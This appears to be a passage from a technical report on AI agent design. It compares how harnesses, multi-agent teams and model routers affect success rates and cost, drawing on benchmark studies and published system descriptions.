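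Some pairings did show a real difference. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely reason is a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen3.8 hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the 73 tasks on which this had happened, twice with each limit. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

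OpenCode was also the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the hard tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. On the other 447 tasks, the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

Harness-Bench reports a different result for Qwen3.8, with OpenCode as its best harness, 3.4 points above Claude Code. The tasks and software versions differed from those in Liu and Han's tests. Yao and colleagues also set the response limit to the maximum each model supports, which may have removed the problem that lowered OpenCode's scores in the earlier tests. If so, that deficit came from one setting that a user could change.

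Cost varied more than success rate across harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much as one in OpenCode in the first round and 4.0 times as much in the second. Claude Code's success rate was not detectably higher, with 41 of 90 attempts succeeding compared with 36 for OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

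Part of the difference comes from the text a harness sends with every model call. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. But a harness with a short prompt can still use more tokens if the model takes more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 141 calls per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three. The difference also depends on the type of work. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost about six times as much in OpenCode as in Claude Code, the opposite of Liu and Han's result.

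### Why the same model fails in some harnesses

MedicalHarness tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. Wang and colleagues ran each pairing three times on every task, which makes it possible to separate the interaction between model and harness from noise. The models had 26 to 120 billion parameters, making them smaller than the leading commercial ones.

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Rerun noise |
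|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The harness and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variation in scores on average, and for 40% on long patient histories. On the data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, noise explained more of the variation than the model did. The result also depends here on which models are included. Across all five, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did on every type of task, but across only the three featured in Wang and colleagues' main results, changing the harness had the larger effect on patient histories.

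Many of the gaps came from runs that never produced an answer. On calculations and patient histories, the proportion of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. For example, Qwen3.6 reached the one-hour limit in 50 of its 96 calculation runs in the ZeroClaw harness, while in Codex and Claude Code it usually produced something that the software could score. On questions that were answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, so a better harness mostly helped the model finish these tasks.

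Wang and colleagues also built a simple harness in which they could switch off one feature at a time. One was a plan that appeared in every prompt and could be updated by the model. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero, and its typical run became much shorter. Qwen3.6's success rate on the same tasks stayed at about 44%.

Another test hid the tools behind a search function. Models had to find a tool and then run it through a separate command, but they often called the tool by its own name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen3.6's 96 calculation runs. Its score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens. Qwen3.8 made a similar error in Goose when it called a file reader that wasn't there. In both cases, the model's usual way of calling tools didn't fit the harness, so a developer may be able to fix the errors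 by changing the tools' names or format.

### Adding specifications and checks

Harness-Bench, MedicalHarness and Liu and Han's study mostly compare general-purpose products. A team can also build a harness for a particular job, with detailed specifications and automatic checks that the agent must use as it works. Naresh Jain tested this approach and described the test in an article on martinfowler.com, a software-engineering site. Foma's *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent, gives Jain's results but doesn't reproduce the experiment.

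Jain asked coding agents to build a web service that takes orders and handles failures in other systems according to precise rules. Some agents worked from a detailed brief alone. Others also received machine-readable specifications, worked examples of the failure cases, and instructions for checking their code against them. Jain ran each setup ten times, then applied 178 acceptance tests that the agents had never seen.

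| Model | Accepted without the harness | Accepted with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Sol passed every run without the harness, so the harness could only add cost. With it, Sol used about 10.5 times as many tokens, and the price per attempt rose from $0.41 to $2.68. Luna, a cheaper model, went from 3 successes to 10 with the harness, an increase that chance would rarely produce even in a test this small. Every Luna run with the harness succeeded, at about $0.27 per accepted run, a third less than Sol without the harness.

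Luna's rejected versions were close to working. Each passed at least 144 of the 178 tests, and the remaining errors were details such as the wrong response code after a timeout or the wrong name for a configuration setting. The specifications and examples covered failures of this kind, so the harness gave Luna extra information about the task as well as a way to check its work. Jain's test can't show how much each contributed. It also covered only one service, with both models at low reasoning effort. Still, Foma's advice to run a model several times before building a harness around it is sensible and takes little effort.

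Results from the software company Ramp give weaker support to the idea that stronger models need less help. Ramp tested 13 models in their developers' own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) compared the difference between each model's two results with its score on a general intelligence index. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. But the index explained only about 30% of the variation (p = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder had almost the same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8.

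### When the harness matters as much as the model

For strong models in established coding harnesses, the model affects success rates considerably more than the harness does, so the claim that "the harness matters as much as the model" doesn't hold in general. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in every harness, while Qwen3.6 never solved more than 15. They also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness, though most of these scores came from single runs.

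The claim is more reasonable when the models are about equally good. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash had nearly identical averages on Harness-Bench, so a team choosing between them could gain more from avoiding a bad harness than from picking the right model. The claim is also reasonable for a cheaper model that nearly succeeds, like Luna in Jain's test, or for one that can't use a harness's tools properly, because the harness can determine whether such a model is usable.

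A harness can have little effect on a model's average score but a large effect on how often the model fully completes a task. GLM-5.3's full-completion rate was 35.8% in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, although its average scores in the two were less than 2 points apart. These figures come from single runs, so the exact size of such gaps is uncertain.

A poor choice of harness can triple the cost of a task, but the choice of model can affect cost far more. In OpenClaw, a Harness-Bench task cost about 32 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 73.1 on average, and 1 cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 67.8.

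Much of the disagreement about harnesses comes from differences in the baseline. The largest gains appear when the weaker setup lacks something the model needs, such as its earlier reasoning and a summarised history on ARC-AGI-3, or precise specifications in Jain's test. Established coding harnesses already provide most of the basics, and switching between them usually changes results much less. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, and tried a version from a year earlier. None of these changes altered the number of hard tasks Claude Opus 5 solved by more than one.

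## Splitting a task among several agents

In the harness comparisons, a single agent handled each task. A harness can also divide a task among several agents, each with its own context window, as the purchasing system did when it sent the three supplier checks to separate subagents. Teams of agents often score higher than one agent, but they also use far more computation, and one agent given the same amount of computation might do just as well.

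### Anthropic's research system

In the orchestrator-worker pattern, an orchestrator splits a task into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company used this pattern for the Research feature in Claude.

When a user asks a question, a lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the harness truncates the context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the subtask. One example in Anthropic's article is finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. For that question, the lead agent might assign a subagent ten of the companies, ask for a table of names with links, recommend company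 websites and official filings, and exclude all other companies.

The subagents search in parallel. After each search, a subagent evaluates the results and chooses its next query. When it finishes, it returns condensed findings to the lead agent, which combines them with the others and decides whether to start more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the source documents to find the passages that support each claim.

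Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and let agents distract each other with constant updates. Short briefs from the lead agent also led subagents to duplicate work. When the lead agent wrote little more than "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others ran overlapping searches on the supply chains of 2025. The engineers responded with more detailed briefs and explicit rules about how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question gets one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten subagents.

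When Anthropic published the article, its lead agent still waited for every subagent in a batch to finish. This meant it couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone off course, and a single slow search could hold up the whole system.

### What the 90.2% gain measures

With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, so this relative gain could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. If the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most 53%. The system did especially well on questions with many independent parts. On the board-member question, the single agent ran slow, sequential searches and failed to find the answer.

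The team also used more tokens. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Later papers sometimes give the second figure the wrong baseline. For example, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) pairs the 90.2% gain over a single agent with "roughly 15× the token cost", but the 15 is relative to a chat. The ratio to a single agent is closer to 4, and even that compares typical use rather than use on the same tasks.

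Anthropic attributes the gain mostly to extra computation, concluding that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

The 80% figure is a correlation, so it doesn't show that giving any agent more tokens would raise its score by a matching amount. For example, an agent that stops too early uses few tokens and also fails. Anthropic also didn't report results for a single agent allowed as many tokens as the whole team. Such an agent's context window would fill up long before it had read as much as ten subagents, so dividing the work is part of what lets this system use the extra tokens.

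### Separating coordination from extra computation

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's lead over one run of a single agent into two parts:

team − one run = (team − best method without communication) + (best method without communication − one run)

The method without communication must have the same computing budget as the team, so that the first bracket measures the effect of coordination and the second measures the effect of extra computation. Nobody knows the best possible method without communication, so researchers usually substitute a majority vote over several independent answers. If the vote uses no more computation than the team, the comparison can overstate the benefit of coordination, because a better method might exist, but it can't understate it.

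In a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues, a single run averaged 67.0% over 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote over five agents' initial answers averaged 74.7%, but when the agents debated their answers, the average was only 71.5%. The improvement over a single run came from collecting more answers, and the debate reduced it by about 3 points.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found a similar pattern in an audit of nine published studies. A team beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them it no longer led when compared with a vote over several samples. Most of those 53 leads over a single run were small enough to be chance. Against votes or single agents with a matched resource, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% isn't an estimate of how often teams fail in general. Many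 of the comparisons also involve debates in which every agent reads the same question, which is quite unlike web research.

Debate is more expensive than the number of agents suggests. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, they use as many tokens as this number of independent answers:

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second counts the messages they read from each other after the first round, where *r* is the length of one message divided by the combined length of a prompt and an answer. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a three-round debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, used about as much compute as 22 independent answers.

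On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, a debate among five agents scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but after debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

The agents had all read the same question, so their messages couldn't add any evidence. Anthropic's subagents read different pages, so they have something to tell each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested agents with different information, on a task of choosing among four candidates. All five agents saw some shared criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. The criteria favouring the right one were divided among them. When one call received all the criteria, the model chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777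 tokens. When the agents had to pool the evidence through debate, they scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and used 23,604 tokens. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases.

A stronger model would probably share evidence better, and the task was designed to mislead agents that saw only part of it. Still, the result shows the risk of splitting material that would fit in one prompt. Subagents have to recognise which facts matter to the others, and they may leave out the decisive one.

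### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

The broadest controlled comparison of teams with single agents uses tasks that require tools. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, announced the study for Google Research with 180 configurations, each a combination of model, benchmark and arrangement of agents. The current version has 260, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It compares five arrangements:

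| Arrangement | How the agents work |
|---|---|
| Single | One agent does the whole task in up to 10 steps |
| Independent | Three agents work without contact, and a final step combines their outputs |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and checks what they return |
| Decentralised | Three agents exchange messages with each other over three rounds of debate |
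| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also send each other a limited number of messages |

The centralised arrangement is the orchestrator-worker pattern. The next table gives average success rates, with "about" where the study reports only a rounded percentage change:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
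| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

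The study's main results are percentage changes relative to the single agent's score. The largest gain was 80.8%, on financial analysis, where the single agent scored 34.9% and the centralised team scored 63.1%. The largest loss was 70.0%, on PlanCraft, where the single agent scored 56.8% and the independent team scored 17.0%. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but this average combines large gains and large losses.

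The structure of the tasks explains the two extremes fairly well. For a question about a company's finances, one agent can read the news while another reads regulatory filings and a third looks at operations. They need to combine their findings only at the end. In PlanCraft, each crafting step uses up some items and creates others, so an agent can't plan its step properly without knowing what the previous steps did to the inventory.

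The study gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps and reports equal budgets for reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But its other figures suggest that total computation wasn't equal. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for single agents. Their overall success rate was almost the same, but they had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accordingly classes the study as approximately matched on iterations. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are still convincing, because they came despite the extra computation. The gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the additional tokens.

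### What "error amplification" measures

The study calculates "error amplification" by dividing the error rate in a team's execution traces by the rate in a single agent's traces. Execution traces are logs of what agents wrote and did during a task. Error amplification was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%. Independent teams therefore failed 1.2 times as often as single agents, and the value of 17.2 should not be read as a ratio of failure rates. Most of the extra errors in the traces evidently did not decide the outcome.

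The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 fits the idea that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. Nothing checks the work of independent agents, so the final step combines whatever they produce. On a separate measure of factual errors, teams whose agents check each other had 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent, while independent teams had 4.6% more. But the study used one amplification figure per arrangement for all six benchmarks. When its statistical model also accounted for other features of the team and task, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success (*p* = 0.658). A developer therefore can't use the 17.2 to estimate how often a particular team will fail.

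### Predicting which arrangement will win

The study also offers a formula that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. The researchers fitted it to some configurations and tested it on others, where it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). Its typical error is therefore only about a fifth smaller than the error from guessing the average success rate every time, since √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79. A simpler version that used just the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little.

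Even so, the study reports that its method picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. The two results are compatible because the formula can rank arrangements correctly even when its predicted success rates are wrong. For example, if it predicts 40% for a single agent and 50% for a centralised team, and the true rates are 60% and 70%, both predictions are 20 points too low but the team is still the right choice.

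When Kim and Liu announced the earlier version, they said the 87% applied to "unseen tasks". The current version describes the test cases as held-out configurations from the same benchmarks, which is an easier test than unseen tasks would be. A harder test used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on BrowseComp-Plus. The formula predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, but the hybrid team didn't do best with any of them. The formula could help developers choose among arrangements for work that resembles one of the six benchmarks, but it's a poor basis for predicting an actual success rate or for choosing an arrangement for a new model or kind of task.

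### The 45% rule

The study's simplest advice is that adding agents helps little once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold comes from the formula, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*P*, where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%, and above that point adding agents makes performance worse.

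Results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench broadly follow this pattern. Where a single agent scored below 45%, a centralised team did better in five cases, equally well in two and worse in two. For example, using a team raised GPT-5 nano's score on SWE-bench from 5% to 35%. Where the single agent scored 45% or more, the team did worse in all nine cases.

Each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of 20 points either way, so chance can create part of the pattern. If a single agent reached 70% partly through luck, most teams would look worse by comparison, while an unlucky score of 5% would make most look better. Some of the effect is also inevitable, since a single agent that already succeeds on 80% of tasks leaves a team little room to improve.

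The statistical support for the threshold is weak too. The 260 configurations come from six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. After the researchers corrected for this, the *p*-value for the term that produces the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out this problem and notes that the study presents 45% as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal law. The threshold is still a reasonable basis for testing a single agent first.

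### Newer tests of one agent against a team

Several studies from 2026 test whether one agent can match a team using the same amount of computation. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares the two on questions that require combining several facts, with the same number of reasoning tokens for each. The single agent did as well as the teams or better. The paper's theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality from information theory. If one agent summarises a document for another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document did, so each handoff can lose information but never add any.

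The argument depends on the single agent using everything in its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela recognise this, and predict that teams become competitive when an agent uses a long context poorly or when the team spends more computation. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes this assumption the central issue in the dispute. The proofs in favour of single agents hold if an agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how much text is in its context. The proofs in favour of teams show that they gain more as tasks get longer and broader. The paper also cites a system by Meyerson and colleagues that gave each step to a separate call and completed a million-step task, too long to fit in a single context, without an error.

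*OrchBench* (2026) tested the effect of context limits in a simulation. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.302 higher in average quality than a single agent, which had to compress its history repeatedly. With 128,000 tokens, the lead shrank to 0.007, and the team did worse in 82% of model-problem combinations. But on the largest problems, which had 100 subtasks, the single agent still compressed its history 240 times on average, and the team kept a lead of 0.362. A simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in real work, but the result agrees with Lewis's coding experiment, in which careful context management helped only when the window was small.

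Real tasks show a similar division. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) compared single agents with several kinds of team, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. With both models, generic teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks and on building software repositories. SAIGE, the paper's adaptive method for using subagents, scored close to the single agent on those two benchmarks and had the best scores on two others, one of them for in-depth research. The single agents scored above 48 out of 100 on all four benchmarks, so SAIGE's gains contradict any strict reading of the 45% rule.

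Teams also outperformed single agents at web research in the scaling study's tests with newer models. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each of the two Gemini 3.0 models. These margins slightly overstate the advantage of teams, because the best of four team arrangements was chosen after the results were known.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, a pilot study on value-added tax, was less conclusive. At matched token use, it found a difference of 0.065 in the team's favour, but the confidence interval included zero. The researchers applied a criterion they had set in advance and treated any advantage for the team as consistent with its larger prompt budget.

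### When to split a task

Splitting is most promising when the subtasks are separable, meaning one agent can finish its part without waiting for another's result. The three supplier checks in the chair order are separable, but the comparison needs their results, so the main model should do it in a single call.

The material should also be too large for one agent to handle well. Three short supplier quotes fit in one context window, and reading them all would take a single agent less work than writing three briefs and three reports. If each supplier had sent hundreds of pages of contracts, separate subagents would make more sense, because each could read one supplier's contracts and return only the terms that affect the order.

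Finally, the agents should share little state, meaning information that changes as they work. This makes most coding tasks a poor fit, according to Anthropic, because fewer of their parts can run in parallel than in research. When subagents produce something long, such as code or a data table, Anthropic recommends that they save it to a file and send the orchestrator a reference, so that the orchestrator doesn't have to summarize the content and risk losing details.

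How much the number of agents matters depends on how they are connected. If every agent can message every other, three agents have 6 one-way channels and ten have 90. With an orchestrator, ten subagents need 20. This helps explain how Kimi's Agent Swarm can use up to 300 subagents, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), which also cites a warning in Claude Code's documentation that returns diminish beyond a handful of teammates. The scaling study tested at most nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven, and with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five. None of the models was trained further for the experiment, so models trained to delegate may manage larger teams.

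Most of these comparisons do not account for time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. A user who needs an answer in five minutes may prefer a team even if a single agent would reach the same answer in an hour with fewer tokens. To find out what the team adds beyond speed, a developer can give one agent the same tools and token budget and compare it with the team on a sample of real tasks. If the task has short answers that software can compare, a vote over several independent runs is a useful third option.

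## Choosing which model does the work

A team that has settled on a harness and a number of agents still has to pick a model for each call. In the chair order, a small, cheap model could probably look up a contract's status, while comparing suppliers might need a stronger one. A router picks the model before any model has answered, whereas a cascade runs a cheap model first and then decides whether to call a stronger one. Both can save money, but routers have so far achieved only a small part of the accuracy gain that a perfect choice would bring.

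### How a router decides

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, divide most routers into a predictor and a selector. An encoder, usually a small language model, first turns the text of the request into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar requests get similar numbers. The predictor uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each model in the pool will answer correctly. The cost estimate comes from each model's price and the likely length of its answer.

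The selector then picks the model *m* with the highest value of

*p*ₘ − *w* × *c*ₘ

where *p*ₘ is the predicted probability of a correct answer and *c*ₘ is the predicted cost. The price weight *w* is the amount of accuracy the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. Lu and colleagues write the rule as (1 − λ)*p*ₘ − λ*c*ₘ, which ranks the models in the same way when *w* = λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0 the router ignores cost.

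Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per call and has a predicted 80% chance of being right, while a strong model costs 20 units and has a 92% chance. With a price weight of 0.005, the cheap model scores 0.795 and the strong one 0.82, so the strong model gets the request. With a weight of 0.01, the scores are 0.79 and 0.72, so the cheap model gets it.

A good choice depends on the router accurately predicting how difficult a request is. The question "Is this contract still valid?" looks easy, but the answer may depend on a clause in an amendment. The operator wastes 19 units if the router overestimates the difficulty. If the router underestimates it, the user may get a wrong answer, and the router has no later step to catch the error.

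### What the predictor learns from

For one kind of training data, developers run every model in the pool on the same questions and mark each answer right or wrong. The simplest predictor, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the training questions most similar to the new request and looks up how each model did on them. If the cheap model solved 16 of the 20 nearest questions, its predicted chance of solving the new one is 80%. Other routers use a neural network trained on the same records.

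The other kind records preferences. People see two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the router is trained to predict which model's answer they would choose. This also works for requests without a single right answer, such as drafting a letter, but people may prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer. RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2024) was an early router trained on preferences. According to *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most research at that time dealt with choosing between one small model and one large one.

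### Trying the cheap model first

In a cascade, an evaluator checks the cheap model's answer and sends the query to the strong model only if that answer fails, so the system doesn't need to predict how well the cheap model will do. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2024, is the best-known early example and tries models in order from small to large.

If a cheap call costs 1 unit, a strong call costs 20 and the check accepts 70% of the cheap answers, the expected cost per request is

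1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units, plus the cost of the check.

Sending everything to the strong model would cost 20 units. A check that costs 1 unit keeps most of the saving, but a judge that costs 10 units per answer brings the total to 17. Rejected requests also take longer, because the user waits for the cheap model's answer, the check and the strong model's answer.

The effect on quality depends on which answers make up the 70%. Suppose the cheap model answers 800 of 1,000 requests correctly. The strong model would get 95% of those 800 right and 70% of the other 200, for a total of 900. In each row below, the check accepts 700 cheap answers, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the strong model would succeed:

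| Wrong cheap answers accepted | Correct cheap answers accepted | Correct answers from the strong model | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 235 | 93.5% |
| 40 | 660 | 245 | 90.5% |
| 80 | 620 | 255 | 87.5% |
| 140 (acceptance at random) | 560 | 270 | 83.0% |

With a good check, the cascade gets more requests right than the strong model alone, because it keeps some of the cheap model's correct answers to requests that the strong model would have got wrong. It gets fewer right once the check accepts more than about 47 of the 200 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 23%. The expected cost is 7 units in every row, so a company that tracked only its bill and its acceptance rate couldn't tell a good check from a random one.

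### How far routers fall short of a perfect choice

Li and colleagues tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. They compared each router with the single model that had the best average, and with an "oracle" that picks a model with a correct answer whenever one exists. No real router can match the oracle, because it uses the results themselves. For a pool of 20 small models with about 7 billion parameters each, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists these averages from the benchmark:

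| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random model | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| Best single model for each dataset | 73.1% |
| Oracle | 91.6% |

The best router gained 3.9 of a possible 23.6 points over the best single model, and RouterDC did worse than using one model for everything. Using one fixed model for each dataset would have beaten all five routers. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that routers mostly learn to tell apart broad subjects such as mathematics and code.

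A second pool contained 13 leading models that differed widely in price, and GPT-5 was the best single model. The best results for any router were a 4% relative gain in accuracy over GPT-5, or a 31.7% lower cost at the same accuracy. These figures are generous because they use the router settings that did best in the test. FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, another method built for a small and a large model, did poorly at cutting cost without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, but it chose from a different pool of models that users couldn't change, so its routing may not explain the whole gap.

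Lu and colleagues compared 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the best were nearly tied. kNN, a simple method, averaged 76.95%, and the top method averaged 77.01%. Li and colleagues had found that Avengers-Pro, a router that groups similar questions, gave almost the best accuracy available at every price, but it came slightly behind kNN when Lu and colleagues tested cost and accuracy together. A team that wants a router therefore has little reason to start with a complicated one.

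Even the best setups in Lu and colleagues' tests scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Most of that gap came from questions that only a few models could answer. On one benchmark with nine models, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. Routers tended to send these questions to models that were strong overall, even when a weaker model was the one that could answer them. This is reasonable when a router has no better information, but it makes routing much like always using the strongest model.

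The oracle's score also includes luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and no router could predict which. Lu and colleagues tested this on their nine-model benchmark by sampling ten answers per model and using the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between answers explains little of the gap there.

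Lu and colleagues expanded the training set more than tenfold, to 302,371 questions, used larger encoders and trained them along with the router, but these changes together raised the accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. They suspect that the request alone doesn't contain enough information to choose a model, and suggest letting routers read part of a model's answer before deciding. This would make routers more like cascades, though FrugalGPT's poor results show that reading an answer isn't enough if the check is weak.

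Li and colleagues found that adding models to a router's pool soon brought little benefit, and that a small, well-chosen pool could beat a larger random one. They knew of no router that weighed response time along with accuracy and cost. Yet on one benchmark of tool use, GLM-4.6 had an estimated response time of 32 seconds and a Qwen3 reasoning model 262 seconds, though their accuracy and cost were similar.

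### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025 OpenAI made a router the default in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on measured correctness, how often people preferred each response, and when users switched models themselves. After a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered instead. Developers could call the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's API.

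OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5's router, or "autoswitcher", was out of service for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). In the full statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, OpenAI also promised to adjust when the router switched models and to make it clearer which model was answering.

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users also disliked the lack of control and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Others thought the router was sending expensive requests to cheaper models, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can't easily test that suspicion, because a router that gives price a high weight and one that misjudges difficulty can both send a hard question to a weak model and return the same poor answer.

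OpenAI soon restored manual control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes* describes a choice between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model, with a limit of 3,000 reasoning-model messages a week. Users could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered. Someone who doesn't know that a mini model answered may conclude that GPT-5 can't do the task, and OpenAI can learn less from users who switch models if they don't know which one they are switching from.

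In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second use of routing, which sent sensitive or emotional messages to models it considered better at handling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that the system chose a model for each message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A user who didn't ask could therefore get answers from two models in one conversation without realising it.

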